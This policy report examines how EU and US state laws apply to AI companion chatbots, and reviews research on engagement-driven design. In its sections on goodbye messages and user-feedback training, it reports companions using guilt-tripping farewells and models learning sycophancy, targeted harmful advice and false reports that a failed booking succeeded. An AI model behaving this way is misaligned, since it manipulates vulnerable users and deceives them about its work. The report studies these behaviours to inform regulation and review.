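# Regulating AI companions and engagement-driven design: the EU AI Act, US disclosure rules and children's online safety law

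## What AI companions are and which laws apply to them

An AI companion, or companion chatbot, is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a friendly, romantic or supportive relationship with a user over many sessions. Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Chai are among the better-known apps, and a 2026 bill analysis from the California Legislature cites an estimate of more than 100 in active use worldwide. These apps typically run on a large language model, the kind of software that powers ChatGPT. The company retrains or instructs the model to play one consistent character with a name, a temperament and often a face and a voice.

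Several features distinguish AI companions from customer-service chatbots. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris. Its report highlights memory, "affective mirroring" (replies that match the user's mood), human-like design and constant availability. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) adds expressions of affection, customisable avatars and unprompted messages. It also reports that users typically know they are talking to software and grow attached anyway. Loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and companions often complement human relationships instead of replacing them.

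### Why ChatGPT can count as a companion

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but people also use it for company. Many users start with a practical task and embrace the relationship only later. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying on a podcast that young people especially use ChatGPT as a therapist and life coach. Whether the law treats such an assistant as a companion depends on the legal definition, which differs between California and New York.

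California defines companion chatbots by what they can do. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, a companion chatbot is an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions are both signs of that capability. The law excludes bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that cannot talk about anything beyond the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the law appears to cover ChatGPT, because people use it for more than technical assistance.

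New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, looks at design. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an AI companion is a system whose design simulates a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

- retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction and keep it going;
- asking emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt;
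- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Here the exclusion covers any system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance. "Primarily" is much looser than "only", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies to ChatGPT. Fraser and colleagues find it unclear whether it does. They want the law to cover general assistants, because many of the most dramatic incidents have involved them.

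New York has since made the argument largely unnecessary for children. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) adds an Article 48 with a wider category, "covered AI companion", which includes any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides ongoing, adaptive responses. A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. ChatGPT will discuss nearly anything, so on a plain reading it is covered.

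### The example app

The example app is an invented product with features common to real companions. Users can chat by text or voice with a character they name. The app stores details in long-term memory, such as a sister's name or the date of a job interview. It sends push notifications ("Your interview is tomorrow. Are you nervous?"), and when a user says goodbye, it replies with an emotional message, such as that it had hoped for a little more time together. Users pay a monthly subscription. They include adults and 15-year-olds in the EU, California and New York.

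A single company develops the app and offers it under its own name, so it is a *provider* under the EU AI Act. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name. Under the California and New York laws, the company is an *operator* because it makes the chatbot available to users in the state. The app clearly meets California's definition, and it meets New York's Article 47 definition because it remembers earlier conversations, discusses personal matters and asks about feelings unprompted.

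### Engagement, satisfaction and dependency

Engagement is how much people use an app, measured in minutes, messages, sessions, days active and the share of users who return. Suppose a woman opens the app nine times on Tuesday and uses it for 70 minutes in total. Those figures measure her engagement, and the app's log can show nothing more.

Satisfaction is the user's considered judgement that the use is worth the time and cost. A man is satisfied if he sees the subscription on his bank statement, thinks back over a month of evening chats and decides he would pay for them again. Dependency is use that a person finds hard to reduce and that continues despite harm or a wish to use less. A student shows signs of dependency if she deletes the app before her exams, reinstalls it the same night and repeats this the following week, losing sleep each time.

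Tuesday's 70 minutes could have come from either the man or the student. This is the central difficulty in reviewing a companion product, because the company has exact figures for engagement but usually much weaker evidence about the other two. It is also why people are suspicious of engagement-driven design, which means choosing features, or training a model, because they raise engagement. The goodbye message is an obvious candidate, since it may lengthen sessions whether or not the people who stay are glad afterwards.

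Altman made a similar distinction when he announced that ChatGPT could again "act like a friend", but only if users wanted it and "not because we are usage-maxxing". Fraser and colleagues, who quote the post, are sceptical and see the change partly as a way to legitimise design that maximises engagement. They also concede that "dependency" is a contested word, since psychologists do not usually apply it to comparable bonds between people. Nor, they acknowledge, has anyone settled how often true dependency occurs.

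### How many people use companions

In a 2025 poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, nearly one in five teenagers said that they or someone they knew had been in a romantic relationship with an AI system. BEUC, which reports the poll, gives 42% for treating an AI companion as a friend, 42% for using one for mental health support and 43% for seeking advice on romantic relationships. The romance question included people the respondents knew, so one well-known case in a school could produce many positive answers. The figure indicates how familiar teenagers are with such relationships, and the share who have had one is probably lower.

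The numbers are smaller when people are asked about their own reliance. In a UK survey of 750 people, published by the Bennett School of Public Policy in October 2025, nearly 1 in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support. About 1 in 5 had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship or dating advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. Only 1 in 50 had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person, a rough estimate because it represents about 15 people.

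Even a small share of users is many people when a service is this large. Character.AI says it handles 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of the volume of Google Search. Fraser and colleagues estimate that more than a million ChatGPT conversations a week involve suicidal thoughts or intent, based on OpenAI's figures of a roughly 0.15% rate and some 800 million users. That estimate measures how often people in distress turn to the chatbot, not whether the conversations help them or make things worse.

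### The cases that moved legislators

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he took his own life in 2024, after a sustained romantic interaction with a companion on Character.AI. Shortly before his death, the chatbot told him to "come home to me as soon as possible". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, alleging that the platform was experimental and lacked guardrails to keep teenagers out of sexual and suicidal conversations. Other families have since filed similar suits, alleging that the product's design fostered dependency and cut their children off from family and friends.

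Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT during a period of acute distress. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. His case widened the debate because he had been using a general assistant rather than a specialised companion app. California named its 2026 child safety law after him. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that Assemblymember Alex Bores invoked his death when the New York legislature passed its own bill.

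The families' claims in these lawsuits are allegations, but political statements tend to present them as fact. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote the California law, describes Raine's death as having come "after coaching by ChatGPT" without mentioning that this is a claim in litigation. The order of events does not show that a chatbot caused harm. A teenager in crisis may talk to a chatbot more because of the crisis, and the chatbot may then deepen it, relieve it or make little difference.

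Fraser and colleagues seem right that the deaths do not establish that companions in general cause such outcomes, but do reveal plausible ways serious harm could happen: intense emotional exchanges, replies that reinforce a harmful belief, and no effective interruption or referral to a human being. The known cases are rare relative to the number of users, but they are probably undercounted, since coroners and clinicians rarely record what a person had discussed with an AI.

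In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

### Where companions fall in the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, four months before Garcia sued. The Act has no category for companions. It sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission describes four levels:

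- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright. Two matter most for companions: harmful manipulation and deception, and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.
- **High risk.** Providers may sell these systems but must first assess risks, keep logs, document the system and arrange human oversight, among other duties. Examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates credit.
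- **Transparency risk.** People should know that they are dealing with a machine. Chatbots are the Commission's own example.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Spam filters and most video games belong here, and the Act adds no rules for them.

A companion normally falls under the transparency level of the EU AI Act. The Act's bans still apply to it, as they do to any AI system whose behavior meets their conditions, but the company avoids the heavy checks before launch that the middle level requires.

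The reason is how the Act defines high risk. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Friendship, romance and emotional support are on neither list. BEUC wants stricter requirements for the more immersive companions. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and has a procedure for adding uses to it.

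An individual companion can still become high-risk because of something else it does. Emotion recognition is an Annex III use that depends on biometric data, which under the draft guidelines includes a person's voice, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The example app's provider would therefore have to consider the high-risk rules if the app inferred a user's sadness from her tone of voice, but not if it inferred it from her typed words, because the emotion recognition rules do not cover text. The Bennett School of Public Policy piece criticises this gap, which is large for a product that infers users' feelings mostly from what they write. A companion might also be high-risk under Annex I if it is built into a toy or qualifies as medical software.

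None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

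### The laws and their dates

Negreiro and Anaç (2026) told members of the European Parliament in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* that the EU has no law specific to AI companions, though several general laws may apply to them. US states have instead written laws specifically for companions. Their 2025 laws deal mainly with disclosure and suicide prevention, while their 2026 laws go further in regulating chatbot design and concentrate on children. California's SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but replaces its separate duties towards users known to be minors with a much longer set, according to the bill text on CalMatters (2026).

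| Law | What it governs | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newer ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are interacting with an AI; marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking duty where the system was on the market before August |
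| EU Digital Services Act | Online intermediary services such as platforms and search engines, with risk assessments and audits for the very largest | 17 February 2024; from August 2023 for the first very large services |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure and suicide-prevention protocols for companion chatbots | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Age assurance, protective defaults, risk assessments and audits for child users | 1 July 2027 for most duties; first audits due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already available |
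| New York General Business Law, Article 47 | Disclosure and crisis protocols for AI companions | 5 November 2025 |
| New York General Business Law, Article 48 | Ban on "unsafe" companion features for users under 18 | 1 January 2027 |

In early December 2026, the company behind the example app already has duties under both AI Act articles in the EU, SB 243 in California and Article 47 in New York. Within weeks, Article 48 will change what the company may offer its 15-year-old users in New York. Most of SB 1119's protections for users of the same age in California take effect in July 2027. It is less certain whether the Digital Services Act applies, because it covers the app only if the app counts as an intermediary service, and a chatbot that generates its own replies doesn't clearly fit that category. Two older EU laws clearly apply. The General Data Protection Regulation covers the app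 because it stores personal conversations, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers it because it sells subscriptions to consumers.

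## Finding the features and training methods that raise engagement

A reviewer can look for engagement-driven design in the product and in the training of the underlying model. Anyone with a phone and a subscription can record the product's notifications, rewards and goodbye messages. In training, companies tune models on signals from users, and a badly chosen signal can produce clingy or flattering replies that no designer wrote.

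### Features in the product

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher followed the same script in each, signing up, creating a character, trying the free features, and then buying in-app currency and a subscription to try the rest. The script also included staying away for 4 and 25 hours to see what the app would send. Two researchers per app independently reviewed the recordings for human-like presentation and for dark patterns, meaning interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. The team counted 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of human-like presentation across the five apps.

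The table below lists the main features to look for. The examples come from this evaluation, except for flattery, which is common in chatbots generally. The last column gives plausible explanations, most of them untested on companion users.

| Feature | Example | How it may hold attention |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Paradot announces that it is creating memories, then pitches an upgrade before the user can view them | Conversations resume where they stopped, and a rival app would have to start from nothing |
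| Notifications and unprompted messages | Linky sends dozens a day, most of them suggestive | They restart a conversation the user had ended |
| Flattery and agreement | A chatbot praises the user's reasoning and endorses the conclusion | Approval is pleasant, and the user comes back for more |
| Claims of feeling | Replika's "diary" describes what the character did and thought while the user was away | The user feels that someone would miss them |
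| Paid or earned intimacy | Relationship levels in Linky, Paradot and Replika unlock features such as more "intimacy" | Leaving means giving up progress |
| Daily rewards | Replika, Linky and Paradot give in-app currency for the first visit each day | Skipping a day forfeits the reward |
| Variable rewards | Linky offers random draws of cards, some rarer than others | The next draw might be the rare one |
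| Appeals on leaving | Nomi answered a user who planned to delete the app with "Wait, please don't go!" | The user stays to reply, out of politeness, curiosity or irritation |

Some evidence supports the explanation of companions' claims to have feelings. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper, Goutbeek (2026) notes that some users report guilt when they cannot give their companion enough attention.

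Several of these features also help users. A companion that remembers a sister's illness spares the user from explaining it again, so memory alone is weak evidence of a company's motives. Where a feature appears and how hard it is to switch off are often better evidence. Linky puts its daily reward on the subscription screen, so anyone who collects the reward also sees the offer. Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for enabling notifications. To stop Linky's messages, a user must find at least four settings on two screens.

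The counts depend on the annotators' judgement. Annotators disagreed about 12% of the entries in the catch-all category for other dark patterns, for instance over whether to include a character's thanks for a purchase. The script also covered only a new user's first days, and the researchers recorded the design without measuring its effect on users' behaviour.

The same team's policy briefing, AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), goes further and treats the choice of known manipulative elements as sufficient evidence of the designer's intent. That inference is reasonable for a daily reward, which someone had to build and which has little purpose other than bringing people back. It is weaker for what a character says, because at least 84 of the 171 human-like instances were in model-generated text or images that the company may never have asked for.

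The example app has at least three of the features in the table: memory, notifications and an appeal on leaving.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

Researchers have studied goodbye messages more closely than any other feature in the table. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins with an audit of six apps. A GPT model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers checked 200 replies per app for emotional manipulation and found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, produced none, so companion apps evidently don't need such messages. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers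 the average to 31%.

The researchers then tested whether the messages keep people chatting. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then send a farewell. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five types of manipulative message taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | What the chatbot wrote | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
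|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Coercive restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |

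All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, and enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to send more messages under every tactic. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing. Participants repeated that they wanted to leave in three-quarters of these conversations, and answered politely, as they might with a person, in 43%. These results are direct evidence that engagement can rise without satisfaction, at least for a minute or so.

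In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so people did not need to be attached to the chatbot for it to work.

These messages can also drive customers away. In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral goodbye and 74 for the message about grabbing the user's arm. The "one more thing" message scored 43, no worse than the neutral one. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer this tactic, which was the most effective and among the least likely to make people want to quit the app. De Freitas (2026), in a later summary also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative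 intent.

The paper reports that such messages raise engagement "up to 14x", but the comparison group, who received a neutral goodbye, hardly wrote anything afterwards. The participants were also paid adults talking to a chatbot they had just started using, so the results may not carry over to teenagers or to people who have used a companion for two years. Many sessions would never trigger the message, since only about a quarter of real users in a preliminary study said goodbye before leaving.

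The example app's line about hoping for a little more time together is closest to the "premature exit" tactic. If users respond as participants did in the experiment, the line would keep them in the conversation about half a minute longer each time they say goodbye.

The audit could not establish where the messages came from. A company might have instructed the model to write them, or the model might have learned them from fiction and role-play in its training data. Training on users' reactions might also have produced them.

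### How a company trains a model on user signals

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The company picks a signal that it can record automatically, such as whether the user kept writing, tapped thumbs-up or came back the next day.
2. It labels past replies with that signal. A reply that got the desired reaction receives a 1 and any other reply a 0.
3. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to read a conversation and a proposed reply and predict the probability of a 1.
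4. It uses these predictions to steer the chatbot. The simple way is to generate several replies and show the user the one with the highest score. The more powerful way, reinforcement learning, changes the chatbot itself so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.
5. It runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old, and compares the results.

Chai, one of the companion apps in the goodbye audit, published an early example. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assumed that a dull reply is one after which the user soon stops writing. In a conversation with *n* chatbot replies, they therefore labelled the last *K* replies 0 and all earlier ones 1. With *n* = 10 and *K* = 2, replies 1 to 8 count as engaging and replies 9 and 10 do not. The reward model learned to estimate

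R(reply) = P(label = 1 | reply, conversation so far).

The chatbot usually drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest R. Chai did not retrain the chatbot on these scores, though the paper lists that as a future aim.

The company also tried a different signal, the button that users press to request a replacement reply. In a 30-day test, it compared reward models trained on three labels with a chatbot that had no reward model:

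| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +24% | +12% |
| The user does not ask for a replacement | +4% | +25% |
| Both | +17% | +30% |

Choosing replies that kept people writing produced the longest conversations, but it was the least effective of the three methods at bringing people back a month later. A company could truthfully deny that it aims for long sessions while training for return visits, so a reviewer should ask about both session length and return visits.

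When Chai trained a reward model to predict which replies users would give the top rating of four stars, conversations grew by only about 1%, which is within the margin of error. One likely reason is that users gave 84% of rated messages four stars, so the rating hardly distinguished a good reply from an average one. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who enjoy a conversation continue it. They never asked users about this, so the results don't show whether longer conversations meant more satisfied users.

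### How training can teach flattery or manipulation

A reward model has no information about why a user reacted well. If people tap thumbs-up more often when a chatbot agrees with them, training makes it agree more often, whether or not the user is right. This tendency to flatter and agree is called sycophancy. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for human well-being, describes the result as confusing empathy with endorsement. A user who says that the neighbours are spying on her may need comfort, but the model has learned that confirming her suspicion also earns approval.

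In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small open model that had already had safety training and trained it further on approval from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users approved of encouragement. In a travel-booking scenario, it learned to report success when the booking had failed, since the user could not see the error.

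The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background. It gave them harmful advice and treated everyone else properly. Two attempted fixes had limited success:

- **Adding safety examples to the training.** This made little difference in the therapy scenario, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data.
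- **Removing harmful conversations from the training data.** This often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the model stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of making the booking.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change in the trained models, so a reviewer who tries a companion only as a confident, well-adjusted adult could miss the problem. But the study had no real users, and the researchers designed the scenarios so that harmful replies would earn approval. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does.

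In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model had flattered users and endorsed plainly bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its trials with a small number of users had looked favourable, as one would expect if people like flattery in the short run.

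Meta has published a fuller account of similar training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes using the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies as a training signal. The researchers chose it partly because it predicted return visits. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The team trained three versions of a Llama model, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

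In live tests, the version with the highest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, and the middle version about 10% more. The 28% gain raised the rate from about 1 heart per 1,000 replies to 1.28 per 1,000. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The tone became noticeably more cheerful, and the helpfulness score fell by 16% in the most heavily trained version.

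That version also began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, because users often give a heart to a friendly closing message. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on users' reactions amplifies whatever accompanies those reactions, in this case goodbyes, so it does not always lengthen conversations.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the problem persists in newer models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users chose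 to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour these conversations. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might also reflect a stable preference for letting someone else decide.

### How companies earn money from longer use

Whether longer use is profitable depends on how the company charges. A user on a flat monthly subscription pays the same for five minutes of chat a day as for five hours, but the longer chats cost the company more because every reply takes computing power. A company that charges this way has more reason to seek renewals than longer chats, so it needs users to feel each month that leaving would be a loss.

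Many companion apps add charges that rise with use. HiWaifu describes some features as free but limits them in the small print, so a heavy user soon has to pay. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined sell in-app currency, which buys gifts for the character or additional generated content. The currency obscures how much real money someone is spending, and leftover coins give them a reason to return.

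Advertising ties revenue most directly to the time users spend. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat, so each return visit produces another ad view to sell. Targeted advertising also gives companies a reason to encourage users to disclose personal information. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add advertising to ChatGPT's free tier, and Goutbeek argues that this brings in the incentives that made social media worse for its users. Meta, for comparison, earned 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising.

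Goutbeek also argues that attachment can lock users in, much as a network of friends keeps people on Facebook. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, users who had formed bonds with it protested, and the company restored it within days. Replika removed erotic role-play, then reversed the decision after users described reactions like those to losing a partner. Both episodes show that attachment has commercial value, but these users may not have been dependent, since satisfied customers also complain when a company removes something they like.

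Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, nearly eight times the length of an average ChatGPT session. The daily figure is remarkable, but the ratio deserves caution because it compares a daily total with a single session, and a person may open ChatGPT many times a day.

A reviewer cannot establish what a company has done from its incentives alone. The history of social media makes it plausible that advertising will change ChatGPT, but the reviewer would still need evidence that its design or training had changed. Companies also have some incentive to avoid crude tactics, since the cruder messages in the goodbye experiments made people more inclined to quit.

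### What companies say they optimise

Companies describe their aims very differently. In the 2023 paper, Irvine and colleagues called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post that it does not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for.

OpenAI also says in the August post that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. That may well be true, but the return rate also measures engagement and cannot separate satisfaction from dependency. Meta found that users who gave more thumbs-up were also more likely to come back, so a company could raise engagement by training on approval even if it ignored both time spent and return visits.

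Outsiders can check some of what companies say. They can repeat the goodbye audit on a new version of an app, count its notifications over a week and see how it responds to a user who wants to cancel. They can also check whether OpenAI honors its commitment, which Goutbeek reports, to label advertisements clearly and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers.

Outsiders cannot see which signals feed the reward model, how much weight each one has or which results decide whether a new version goes live. Fraser and colleagues regard OpenAI's self-regulation as world-leading on the risks of unhealthy relationships with chatbots but light on accountability and transparency. The missing information can fit in a small table. Meta's paper includes one with three reward weights for three versions of a model, from which readers can see exactly how hard the company pushed for heart reactions.

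## Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a chatbot to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, even to apps that were already on the market. California, New York, Maine and Utah have their own notice rules, which differ mainly in what triggers the notice.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest explanation of the EU duty. The Commission approved the text on 20 July but left formal adoption until translations were ready, according to its covering communication (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes the guidelines as adopted and has offered them in 23 languages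 since its update of 5 November.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them partly for the authorities that enforce Article 50, so a company that ignores the guidelines is taking a risk.

### Who must give the notice, and when

The duty falls on the provider, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the app. A company that retrains another firm's AI system and offers the result under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, so it cannot leave the notice to the original supplier.

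The Commission explicitly lists companions among the systems that must carry a notice. An interaction counts even if the user didn't start it, so the duty covers a message from the AI such as "Your interview is tomorrow. Are you nervous?" A company must still give notice even if its staff could take over a chat. AI-written replies are exempt only if human staff are really the ones talking to the user and they properly review and send each reply.

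The notice must come no later than a person's first interaction with the system. The European Commission is less clear about whether it must be repeated on later visits. Paragraph 40 of the July text says that a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough. Under paragraph 143, the information should be given at least once "at the start of an interactive session", which could mean every session. Giving the notice at the start of every session is safer, and it also reaches anyone else who uses the same phone.

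### What counts as a clear notice

Providers can choose the format, as long as people will notice the message, understand it and be able to tell it apart from everything else on the screen. The European Commission suggests a plain label near the text box, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", or a spoken statement at the start of a voice call. It considers the following insufficient on their own:

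- a sentence in the terms and conditions;
- a watermark or metadata that users cannot perceive;
- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs";
- a distinctive tone at the start of a call.

If children may use the system, the notice must be child-friendly and easy to understand. A company cannot avoid this requirement by aiming its app at adults, because the Commission counts anyone reasonably likely to use it, and an app open to the general public will reach some children.

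The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks what it is or the conversation suggests that the user is confused about this. A companion that answers "Are you a real person?" with "I'm as real as you are, silly" would violate this requirement, even with an AI label at the top of the screen.

### When the AI is too obvious to need a notice

Article 50(1) makes an exception where the interaction with an AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". EU consumer law uses much the same standard for the average consumer. To apply the exception, a provider works out who is likely to use the system, then asks what an average member of that group would realise. If the group includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must assume a lower level of awareness.

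The European Commission wants authorities to read the exception for obvious AI narrowly, applying it only when there is almost no doubt. Its examples of obvious AI include a coding tool available only to professional developers and a character in a single-player video game. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify. The Commission's guidelines also rule out the exception for apps that are open to vulnerable members of the public, who may be less likely to recognise them as AI.

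That leaves almost no room for a consumer companion to skip the notice. Common features such as a human profile picture, a natural voice and highly personalised conversation also count against it. A company could still argue in court that anyone who downloads an "AI friend" and picks its hair colour knows it is an AI. The argument has some force, since the Act refers to a reasonably well-informed person and the guidelines are only an interpretation. But few companies would gain much by winning, because a notice takes only one line of text.

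### Reminders during a conversation

In paragraph 40, the European Commission also says that periodic reminders and disclosures that respond to the context "are likely to be necessary" where people may form emotional attachments or dependencies, such as with AI companions. It also mentions children, people in distress and people at risk of "addiction-like behaviours".

The guidelines set no interval between notices, and they warn against "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring a message that appears too often. A provider therefore has to choose a schedule and be ready to defend it. A company that shows its companion users only one notice, at sign-up, is not automatically breaking the law, but it would have to explain why the Commission's example does not fit its product.

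### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is whichever is lower. The maximum is therefore €30 million for a large company with a turnover of €1 billion and €300,000 for a small company with a turnover of €10 million. When setting a fine, authorities consider factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

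National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty for most systems. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model it runs on, as with ChatGPT. A small companion app that runs on a licensed model would normally answer to a national authority. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain.

### Marking what the companion generates

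Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, so that people can later check where the content came from. Users may never notice these marks. Since 2 December 2026, the duty has also covered older AI companions.

The European Commission allows an exception to the marking requirement when content is generated in real time, consumed immediately and never stored or shared. Marking must also be technically infeasible, and users must know that the content is artificial. A live voice call might qualify if nobody records it, but a selfie of the character that the user can save would not.

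### Reading emotions from voice and from text

Companions often adjust their replies to how the user seems to feel. Under Article 50(3), the *deployer* of an emotion recognition system (the organisation that uses it under its own authority) must tell the people exposed to the system that it is operating. A company that develops a companion and also runs it as a service can be both provider and deployer.

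The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data means personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. EU data protection law also requires that the data make it possible to identify the person, but the Act does not. A voice recording can reveal pitch, volume and tremor, which are characteristics of the speaker's body and behaviour. The meaning of typed words is not a measurement of the person who typed them.

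The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples that show where the line runs:

| What the app analyses | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The content or tone of typed text | No | It does not use biometric data |
| The rhythm of the user's typing | Yes, if used to infer emotion | Keystrokes are behavioural biometric data |
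| Pitch, tone and volume of the voice | Yes, if used to infer emotion | A call-centre system that does this is one of the draft's examples |
| A smile on a video call | Only if the app goes on to infer an emotion | Merely observing an expression does not count |
| Signs of tiredness | No | Fatigue is a physical state |

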